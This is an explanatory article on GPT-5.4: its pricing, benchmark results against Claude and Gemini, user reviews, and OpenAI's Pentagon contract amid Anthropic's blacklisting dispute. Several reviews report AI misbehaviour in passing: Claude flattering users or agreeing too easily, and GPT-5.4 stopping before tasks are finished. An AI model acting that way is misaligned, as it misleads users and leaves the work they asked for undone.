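| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Better results than the previous Astra on demanding tasks, with fewer output tokens |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. It also released GPT-6.2 Sol together with GPT-6.2 Astra.

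OpenAI has also been removing GPT-5.4's successors from ChatGPT quickly. It retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex on October 14, according to Releasebot, and plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on December 23. Each will have been available there for less than six months. Anyone who wants to use one model for longer has to use the API.

### What the same work costs now

Some of OpenAI's prices have fallen since March, but its top models have become more expensive. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, four times GPT-5.4's input price and more than three times its output price.

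The next tier down has become cheaper. In August, OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol's input price by 20% to $4 and its output price by 33% to $20, in a promotion lasting until at least November 21. The original prices must have been about $5 and $30, double those of GPT-5.4. GPT-6.1 Sol launched in September at $2 for input and $10 for output, which is 20% and 33% less than GPT-5.4.

OpenAI charges $0.10 per million cached tokens to reuse a prompt with GPT-6.1 Sol, down from $0.25 with GPT-5.4. But it now also charges $2.50 per million tokens to store a prompt in the cache. Developers save the most if they reuse the same long instructions many times, and lose money if they store a prompt and never use it again.

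With the same number of tokens and no caching, writing the program from the earlier example would cost about $0.20 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a third less than with GPT-5.4. Summarizing the contract would cost $0.22, compared with $0.28 with GPT-5.4 and $0.203 with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

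## How did GPT-5.4 compare with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro?

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 was about level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on broad tests and slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its Pro version set a record on a very hard mathematics test. But Gemini was much cheaper to run, and many reviewers still preferred Claude's visual design and its ability to work out what they wanted.

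Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was popular with programmers and business customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's leading general model, was available as a preview and could process audio and video as well as text and images.

### The scores side by side

OpenAI's main launch tables compared GPT-5.4 only with older OpenAI models, so comparing it with other companies' models requires other sources. Some of the figures below come from the independent organizations Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI, and ARC Prize (the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles). The rest are the companies' own launch figures.

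| Test | Source of the scores | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 57 | – | 53 | 57.2 |
| Cost of running the index | Artificial Analysis | $2,951 | – | $2,486 or $4,970 | $892 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize for OpenAI's models; the makers for the others | 74.0% | 83.3% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | OpenAI for GPT-5.4; Epoch AI for Pro | 47.6% | 50% | – | – |
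| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | OpenAI for GPT-5.4; Epoch AI for Pro | 27.1% | 38% | – | – |
| BrowseComp | The makers | 82.7% | 89.3% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | The makers | 92.8% | 94.4% | 91.3% | 94.3% |

Gemini scored higher than the standard GPT-5.4 on every test in the table that lists a Gemini score, though the difference on the index is negligible. GPT-5.4 Pro did better than Gemini on the three tests where both have scores, but it cost far more.

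### A tie on the index, at three times the cost

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of ten benchmarks, most of them related to economically useful work. *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reported that GPT-5.4 led three of the ten. It also came first in the separate coding and agent rankings, but was only one point ahead of Gemini in coding and one point ahead of Claude in agent work.

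The Batch attributes these results to GPT-5.4 Pro, almost certainly by mistake. It reports a cost of $2,950, nearly the same as the $2,951 that Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* gives for the standard model. Pro costs 12 times as much per token, so a run of the same length would have cost about $35,000.

Gemini finished the same tests for $892. Its price per token was only 20% lower than GPT-5.4's, so its run would have cost $1,115 at GPT-5.4's prices. Most of the cost difference came from token use. Gemini used 56 million tokens, according to AIgazine, and The Batch estimated that GPT-5.4 needed twice as many to reach the same performance.

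It isn't clear whether GPT-5.4 cost less than Claude Opus 4.6, because sources disagree on Claude's cost. The Batch gives $2,486 for Claude at its maximum setting, while Mowshowitz gives $4,970 for that setting and $1,451 for the normal one. GPT-5.4 therefore cost 19% more than Claude at its maximum setting by The Batch's figure, or 41% less by Mowshowitz's.

Running the same independent tests cost $2,304 with GPT-5.2 and 28% more with GPT-5.4. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.4's efficiency would make up for its higher price, but on these tasks any token savings didn't cover the increase. The index score rose from 51 to 57.

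GPT-5.4 produced 74 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis's measurements, compared with 47 for Claude and 114 for Gemini.

No single model led all the smaller tests that Mowshowitz collected. GPT-5.4 scored 94.6% on a test of the programming language Haskell, ahead of Gemini's 92% and Claude's 90.2%. Vals AI's overall ranking put it below both Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model. In a tournament of the card game Magic: The Gathering, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort narrowly lost its semifinal to the older Gemini 3 Pro, which then beat Claude Opus 4.6 in the final.

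GPT-5.4's clearest weakness was factual recall, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far higher on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, only 2.3 points above Claude Opus 4.6.

### ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, which makes memorized knowledge less useful than in most tests. The average person scores about 60%, according to the website glia.ca.

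AIgazine reported ARC Prize results in which GPT-5.4 solved 74.0% of the puzzles at $1.52 each and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 83.3% at $16.41 each. OpenAI's own table lists 73.3% for the standard model.

Each additional puzzle that Pro solved cost about $160. On 100 puzzles, the standard model would solve 74 for $152, and Pro would solve about 83 for $1,641.

Google had the better standard model and the highest score overall. Its Gemini 3 Deep Think, which like GPT-5.4 Pro spends more computation on each problem, scored 84.6%. Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though The Batch lists it at 74.0%, the same as GPT-5.4.

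### Web research and science questions

On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the standard GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than both rivals, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored highest. These differences are hard to interpret because each company tested its model with its own search system. But users praised GPT-5.4's research. Knud Berthelsen, one of those Mowshowitz quoted, thought it kept up with Opus 4.6 in most things and was "MUCH better at search".

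GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts get about 65% right, and people from other fields about 34%. The top three models in the table are within 1.6 points, or about three questions, of one another. The test had become too easy to separate the best models, as glia.ca also concluded.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard expert questions in many subjects, GPT-5.4 scored 39.8% without tools and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42.7%. The Batch placed GPT-5.4 Pro just behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

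### The FrontierMath record

FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4, the top level, had 48 problems in March, compared with 290 in Tiers 1–3. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, so it doesn't have to prove anything.

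OpenAI gave Epoch AI access to GPT-5.4 before its release. Epoch AI reported in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4, more than any earlier model.

OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to much of it. It has all the problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI keeps the rest secret, which provides a way to check whether the access helped:

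| | With solutions available to OpenAI | With solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, it should have done better on the problems in the middle column. It did somewhat better on them in Tiers 1–3, but it did much better on the withheld problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI found that neither difference was statistically significant. The results therefore give no good evidence that the access raised the score, but the groups are too small to rule out a modest effect.

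GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that all earlier models had failed. Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint (a paper posted online before formal publication) that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding and using an obscure result is a valuable research skill, but the problem was meant to test a different one.

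Epoch AI then ran the standard GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4 at xhigh reasoning effort. It solved 38% of the problems at least once, matching GPT-5.4 Pro's score from a single run. However, using ten attempts in place of Pro works well only if someone can identify the correct answer among them.

In one of those runs, the standard model solved a second problem that every earlier model had failed to solve. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, wrote the problem and said he had been curating it for about 20 years. He called the solution clean and almost human, and described the experience as "my personal move 37", a reference to a surprising move by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to Garry's List, this was one of the problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI.

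With these two, AI models had solved 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems at least once.

### An unsolved research problem

Epoch AI also maintains a list of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them in tests before the release. It made some new observations about one problem, but that problem's author had expected observations of that kind and considered them fairly uninteresting.

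Two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, soon got further by using GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem contributed by the mathematician Will Brian, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. The problem was a conjecture that Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and hadn't been able to settle since. Epoch AI lists it as "Moderately Interesting", the category Brian chose. Brian planned to publish the solution and offered Barreto and Price coauthorship.

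GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve the problem, but when Epoch AI tried others in its own test software, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and the standard GPT-5.4 could all solve it at least some of the time. Which model solved it first may have depended partly on which one people happened to try.

Some users interested in mathematics were less impressed than the record suggests. One, Acer, told Mowshowitz's readers that GPT-5.4 Pro had more creative ideas than GPT-5.2 Pro but was more careless and worse at mathematics overall. Another saw no leap in its ability to prove things but agreed that it was "better at getting the right answer". This fits the FrontierMath results, because the test grades only the answer.

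Claude's weaker mathematics is also a poor guide to its programming ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that Anthropic's models did better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general ability would predict.

### What users preferred

Human-preference rankings ask people to choose between two models' answers, usually without knowing which model wrote which. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Intelligence Index but trailed in some of these rankings, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an earlier article in The Batch. People evidently valued qualities that the index didn't measure.

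Mowshowitz wrote that benchmarks had "never been less useful" for choosing among the top models. He based his review mainly on his own use and on dozens of other people's comments. He had thought Opus 4.6 better than OpenAI's earlier models for nearly everything, but concluded that GPT-5.4 put OpenAI "back in the game". He now gave difficult questions to both GPT-5.4 and Claude, and usually didn't bother with Gemini.

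Mowshowitz polled his followers, and 40% of those who chose GPT for coding said they were switching to it because of GPT-5.4. There was less switching for other work. He thought his followers probably favored Anthropic, which makes the coding result more impressive. But people who answer a poll in a model's first days may not stick with their choice.

The Batch wrote that GPT-5.4 had overtaken Claude "for the moment" and was challenging Gemini for first place, but that its higher price largely canceled out its better efficiency.

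### Literal instructions

Users disagreed most about how well GPT-5.4 understood what they wanted. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, said the model followed instructions so precisely that its reviewer had to learn a different way of working after using Claude. Claude was often good at guessing what the user meant, whereas "GPT 5.4 just does what you say to do". The reviewer expected newcomers to prefer Claude and people who direct many agents at once to prefer GPT-5.4.

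Petr Baudis used GPT-5.4 and Claude equally for several days of ordinary software work and sometimes gave them the same task. He found GPT-5.4 more pleasant than GPT-5.3-Codex but worse than Claude at explaining things and inferring his intentions. It could skip a step he thought was obviously necessary, then add complexity he hadn't asked for. He had to run GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort to get good results, while Claude was good enough at medium, so GPT-5.4 took longer.

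In *GPT-5.4 beat human performance on desktop tasks and missed a question*, natesnewsletter told GPT-5.4 that a car needed washing and the car wash was 100 meters away, then asked whether to walk or drive. The model recommended walking and discussed exceptions such as icy conditions, but overlooked that the car had to get there too.

Other users had the opposite experience. Conrad Barski said GPT-5.4 quickly noticed mistakes in his requests and worked out what he meant. He also gave it a link to a forum post about unofficial software for a handheld game console. The model adapted the installation script from Windows to Linux, prepared a memory card and guided him through the rest of the installation.

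Some programmers chose GPT-5.4 even though they preferred another model. Joe Devon still slightly preferred Opus in Claude Code, but he planned to use GPT-5.4 for most of his work so he could move to a cheaper Claude plan. He liked how OpenAI's models wrote code and thought he could get better at prompting them.

### Writing style

GPT-5.4's writing was a clear improvement on GPT-5.2's. The journalist Kelsey Piper called its prose "consistently not-annoying" and said the model did well on medium-sized research projects, although it sometimes timed out repeatedly on harder settings. Simon Smith said it was the first model that could edit his writing without changing his style. He also considered Claude Opus 4.6 a great editor, but said it tended to remove his voice even when he told it not to.

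Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, found Claude Opus 4.6 more inclined than GPT-5.4 to flatter the user or agree too easily in conversation. Mowshowitz found that GPT-5.4 disagreed with him strongly, including when he thought it was wrong. He preferred that to agreement it couldn't justify.

Some admirers of GPT-5.4 still thought Claude wrote better. Eleanor Berger, for example, considered GPT-5.4 the best model overall and saw no reason to keep using Claude for code, but she found GPT-5.4's writing style slightly worse than Claude's or Gemini's. She hadn't yet tested how much custom instructions would improve it.

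The most specific complaint came from David Jacobson, who said that nearly every response ended with a clickbait offer, such as one to reveal three things "that most people miss". Others complained about constant follow-up questions and about jokes involving gremlins and goblins.

### Front-end design

OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's front-end work only with that of its earlier models, but reviewers compared it with Claude's and Gemini's. Shumer, a great admirer of GPT-5.4, wrote that its taste in front-end design was "FAR behind" both. He called this the main thing OpenAI needed to fix before he could stop using other models.

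Another user thought GPT-5.4 was great at back-end code, the part of a website that users don't see, but Claude was still better at the front end. Smith, who was pleased with the editing, was also less pleased with the design.

Shumer also complained that GPT-5.4 kept stopping before finishing its tasks in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would be able to fix the problems Shumer had listed.

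### How long did its position last?

GPT-5.4 never clearly led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.2 points ahead from the start. After seven weeks, GPT-5.5 replaced it as OpenAI's best model. Artificial Analysis says it has since rebuilt the index, which now uses nine different or updated tests. By August, its *GPT-5.4 (Xhigh)* listed a score of 39, which can't be compared with the 57 from March but was well above the median of 27 for similar models.

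GPT-5.4 scored 47.6% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. Todd (2026) reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September, almost double GPT-5.4's score, which suggests that models had improved substantially in six months. Todd had predicted 32% by the end of 2026, a level that GPT-5.2 had already passed.

But Epoch AI had changed the test in between, releasing a second version on June 12 after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 of the roughly 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). If every error had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only about 57% on the original version.

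The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmarks, reported GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the corrected problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led the new rankings:

| | GPT-5.4 Pro, March version | GPT-5.4 Pro, June version | Claude Fable 5, June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 82.5% | 87% |
| Tier 4 | 38% | 58.5% | 88% |

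GPT-5.4 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 rose by more than 32 points, presumably because most of its answers marked wrong on faulty problems had been right. In June it still ranked fourth of 29 models on Tiers 1–3 and fifth of 30 on Tier 4.

The fairer figure to compare with September's 94% is therefore 82.5%, assuming the 94% comes from the corrected version. The best model's failure rate fell by about two-thirds, from 17.5% to 6%. Progress was faster on Tier 4, where GPT-5.4 Pro failed 41.5% of the corrected problems and Claude Fable 5, three months newer, failed 12%.

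GPT-5.4 scored about 74% on ARC-AGI-2 in March 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

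## How did the Defense Department contract affect the launch?

On February 27, 2026, the US government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the military's classified networks. GPT-5.4 came out six days later, during a protest against ChatGPT. The protest helped make Claude the most popular iPhone app in the United States, but it probably cost ChatGPT only a small share of its users. OpenAI could have adjusted the launch date because of the protest, but it must have started preparing the model long before.

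### What Anthropic refused

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed in 2025 to develop AI prototypes for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years.

The dispute with Anthropic began that fall, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). The department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, but Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. The department asked for wording that allowed "all lawful uses" instead.

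By mid-February, the department was threatening to cut ties with Anthropic and label it a "supply chain risk", according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon officials threaten to blacklist Anthropic over its military chatbot policies* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept, but Anthropic refused on February 26.

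Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said the company supported every lawful use of AI for national security except autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights.

Hegseth answered that the military needed "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic’s models for every LAWFUL purpose", in a statement that *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Nguyen, 2026) reproduces. On this view, the law, rather than a supplier's terms of use, should limit what the military does. He also argued that a model with too many restrictions could stop working in the middle of an operation.

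### The government's response

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation minutes later. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the designation was believed to be the first for an American company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and allowed six months to move Anthropic's work to another provider.

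The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. On the day of GPT-5.4's launch, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. A company that builds radar under a military contract, for instance, couldn't use Claude as a direct part of that contract but could still use it for payroll.

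### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's deal with the Pentagon on the night of February 27. He said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). These sounded like the two limits over which Anthropic had just lost its government work.

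The next day, OpenAI published some of the contract's wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the AI "for all lawful purposes", essentially the term Anthropic had refused to accept. The contract adds limits, but they mostly refer to existing rules. For example, the AI may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit doesn't apply to a weapon if no rule requires human control of it.

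OpenAI relied more on practical safeguards. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI would operate its own safety filters, and its security-cleared staff would help the government use the models. The company said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI also ruled out a third use, high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

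There is a good argument for the cloud restriction, because OpenAI can check what happens on systems it runs, whereas a contractual promise depends on the customer keeping it. But the restriction does nothing to prevent surveillance, which doesn't require a model on a drone. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. That is plausible for a weapon that has to work without a connection, but one with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a distant server.

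OpenAI also said the contract would hold the department to current law and policy even if these changed later. The published clauses name several laws and a directive on autonomous weapons, including the directive's date, but none explicitly makes this promise.

OpenAI amended the contract's terms on March 2. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but didn't mention purchased data. An agency could, for example, buy phone location records from a data broker and ask the model who attended a protest. The new version prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought commercially, but doesn't cover unintentional surveillance. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

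### Criticism from Anthropic, users and staff

Amodei called OpenAI's defense messaging "safety theater", according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. On March 5, he apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post that he said was written within hours of the February 27 announcements. He added that even OpenAI had later called its announcement confusing.

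OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the blacklisting, telling the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply chain risk and asking it to offer every AI company the same contract terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The brief is evidence that some staff opposed the government's treatment of Anthropic, but not necessarily OpenAI's contract.

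In September, Biddle obtained a contract document through a freedom of information lawsuit. In it, the department asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document showed that OpenAI had signed an updated contract on February 6, three weeks before the classified deal. OpenAI said the clause came from a draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later. Biddle had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. It remains unclear whether the final contract includes the clause.

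### How many users did ChatGPT lose?

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, which come from the app research company Sensor Tower. On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher than the day before, or almost four times as many. From then until March 3, they averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days.

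The table gives other US figures, each as a change from the previous day:

| | Friday, Feb. 27 | Saturday, Feb. 28 | Sunday, Mar. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Sensor Tower published percentages but not the number of uninstalls, so the 295% figure doesn't show how many people left. If 0.1% of users normally delete the app each day, three times that rate for four days would remove an extra 0.8% of users. Someone who deletes the app can keep using ChatGPT on the web and may still be paying for it.

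ChatGPT's daily users fell by about 17% from Friday to Sunday but were only 2% lower than the previous week, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Visits to ChatGPT's US website had a larger weekly drop, of 17%. But the dates Sensor Tower gives are Sunday, March 1, and Monday, February 23, so the weekend could explain part of that drop too.

Reviews of ChatGPT followed a similar pattern. One-star ratings in Apple's App Store rose by 775% on Saturday, doubled on Sunday, and rose by 480% on Monday to more than 5,000. Saturday's jump was therefore from roughly 50 reviews to 430. Monday's total was much more significant, although people can leave a bad review and keep using the app.

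Claude benefited a lot, rising from 124th in the US App Store on January 28 to first on February 28. It stayed there through at least March 3, with ChatGPT second. On March 2, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it was also the most downloaded app across all phone systems in the US that day.

A top ranking shows that many people are installing an app, not that it has the most users. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times Claude's. Claude's US daily users grew by about 27% over the three days in the table. If that 60-to-1 ratio held in the United States and every added user had switched from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.5% of its audience. Some people may have tried Claude because of the news and kept using both.

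None of these figures covers canceled ChatGPT subscriptions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026) mentioned a "wave of user cancellations" but gave no number. Sensor Tower reported that Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on Friday and another 25% on Saturday, so some of the new interest came from paying customers.

### Did users come back after the launch?

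Sensor Tower's figures end on March 3, two days before GPT-5.4 came out, so they can't show whether the model brought anyone back. ChatGPT's worldwide daily users had already risen by 3% on March 2. ContentGrip reported that the app had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide despite the backlash, and that Claude's web traffic had grown by 43% in a month.

Mowshowitz's poll suggests that GPT-5.4 attracted some programmers. But he didn't ask whether they had stopped using OpenAI's products because of the contract, and professional programmers may have cared more about the model's ability than ordinary ChatGPT users did.

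### Was the launch timed to change the subject?

Neither *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* nor The Next Web's article cites an internal document or an employee saying that the contract affected GPT-5.4's launch date. The suspicion that it did is understandable, because GPT-5.4 came out only two days after GPT-5.3 Instant, and the first article noted that OpenAI offered no explanation. The Next Web suggested that OpenAI considered staying in the news as important as any improvement in its models.

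OpenAI couldn't have prepared the launch in the six days after the deal. Several outside organizations and customers had already tested the model, and the Excel add-in was ready on launch day.

The launch date also fits OpenAI's usual schedule. GPT-5.4 arrived 12 weeks after GPT-5.2, and the other gaps between main releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 were 14, 4 and 7 weeks. Nolan attributed the launch to OpenAI's competition with Anthropic for business customers, a motive that long predated the contract.

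OpenAI could still have moved the release by a few days. This is easy to do with a finished model, and the company had an obvious reason to want better news that week. A launch schedule from before February 27 would show whether the date changed. Without one, OpenAI had most likely already planned to release GPT-5.4 around then.

If OpenAI hoped to change the subject, it only partly succeeded. Nolan's launch report didn't mention the contract, but The Next Web brought it up in its second paragraph. On March 6, the day after the launch, protesters displayed "killer robots" in front of the Capitol.

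### The dispute since March

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws against it. The company pointed out that the government was calling Claude a security risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. The government's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the department had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that didn't trust Claude could simply stop buying it.

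The two courts reached opposite conclusions:

| | San Francisco district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views | The department could reasonably treat Claude's restrictions as a risk to military operations |

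Judge Rita Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But MeriTalk noted that the ruling still allowed the department to choose another supplier by lawful means.

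The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" wasn't the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The objection is strong because Anthropic had told the department exactly what it wouldn't allow. The majority thought a restriction disclosed in advance could still make a military operation fail.

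Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems, but other agencies can still buy from Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

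OpenAI's military work has grown since then. On February 9, before the classified deal, the company had announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. The department approved ChatGPT for unclassified work on August 31 after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). About three million military and civilian workers can now use it there, along with xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini.
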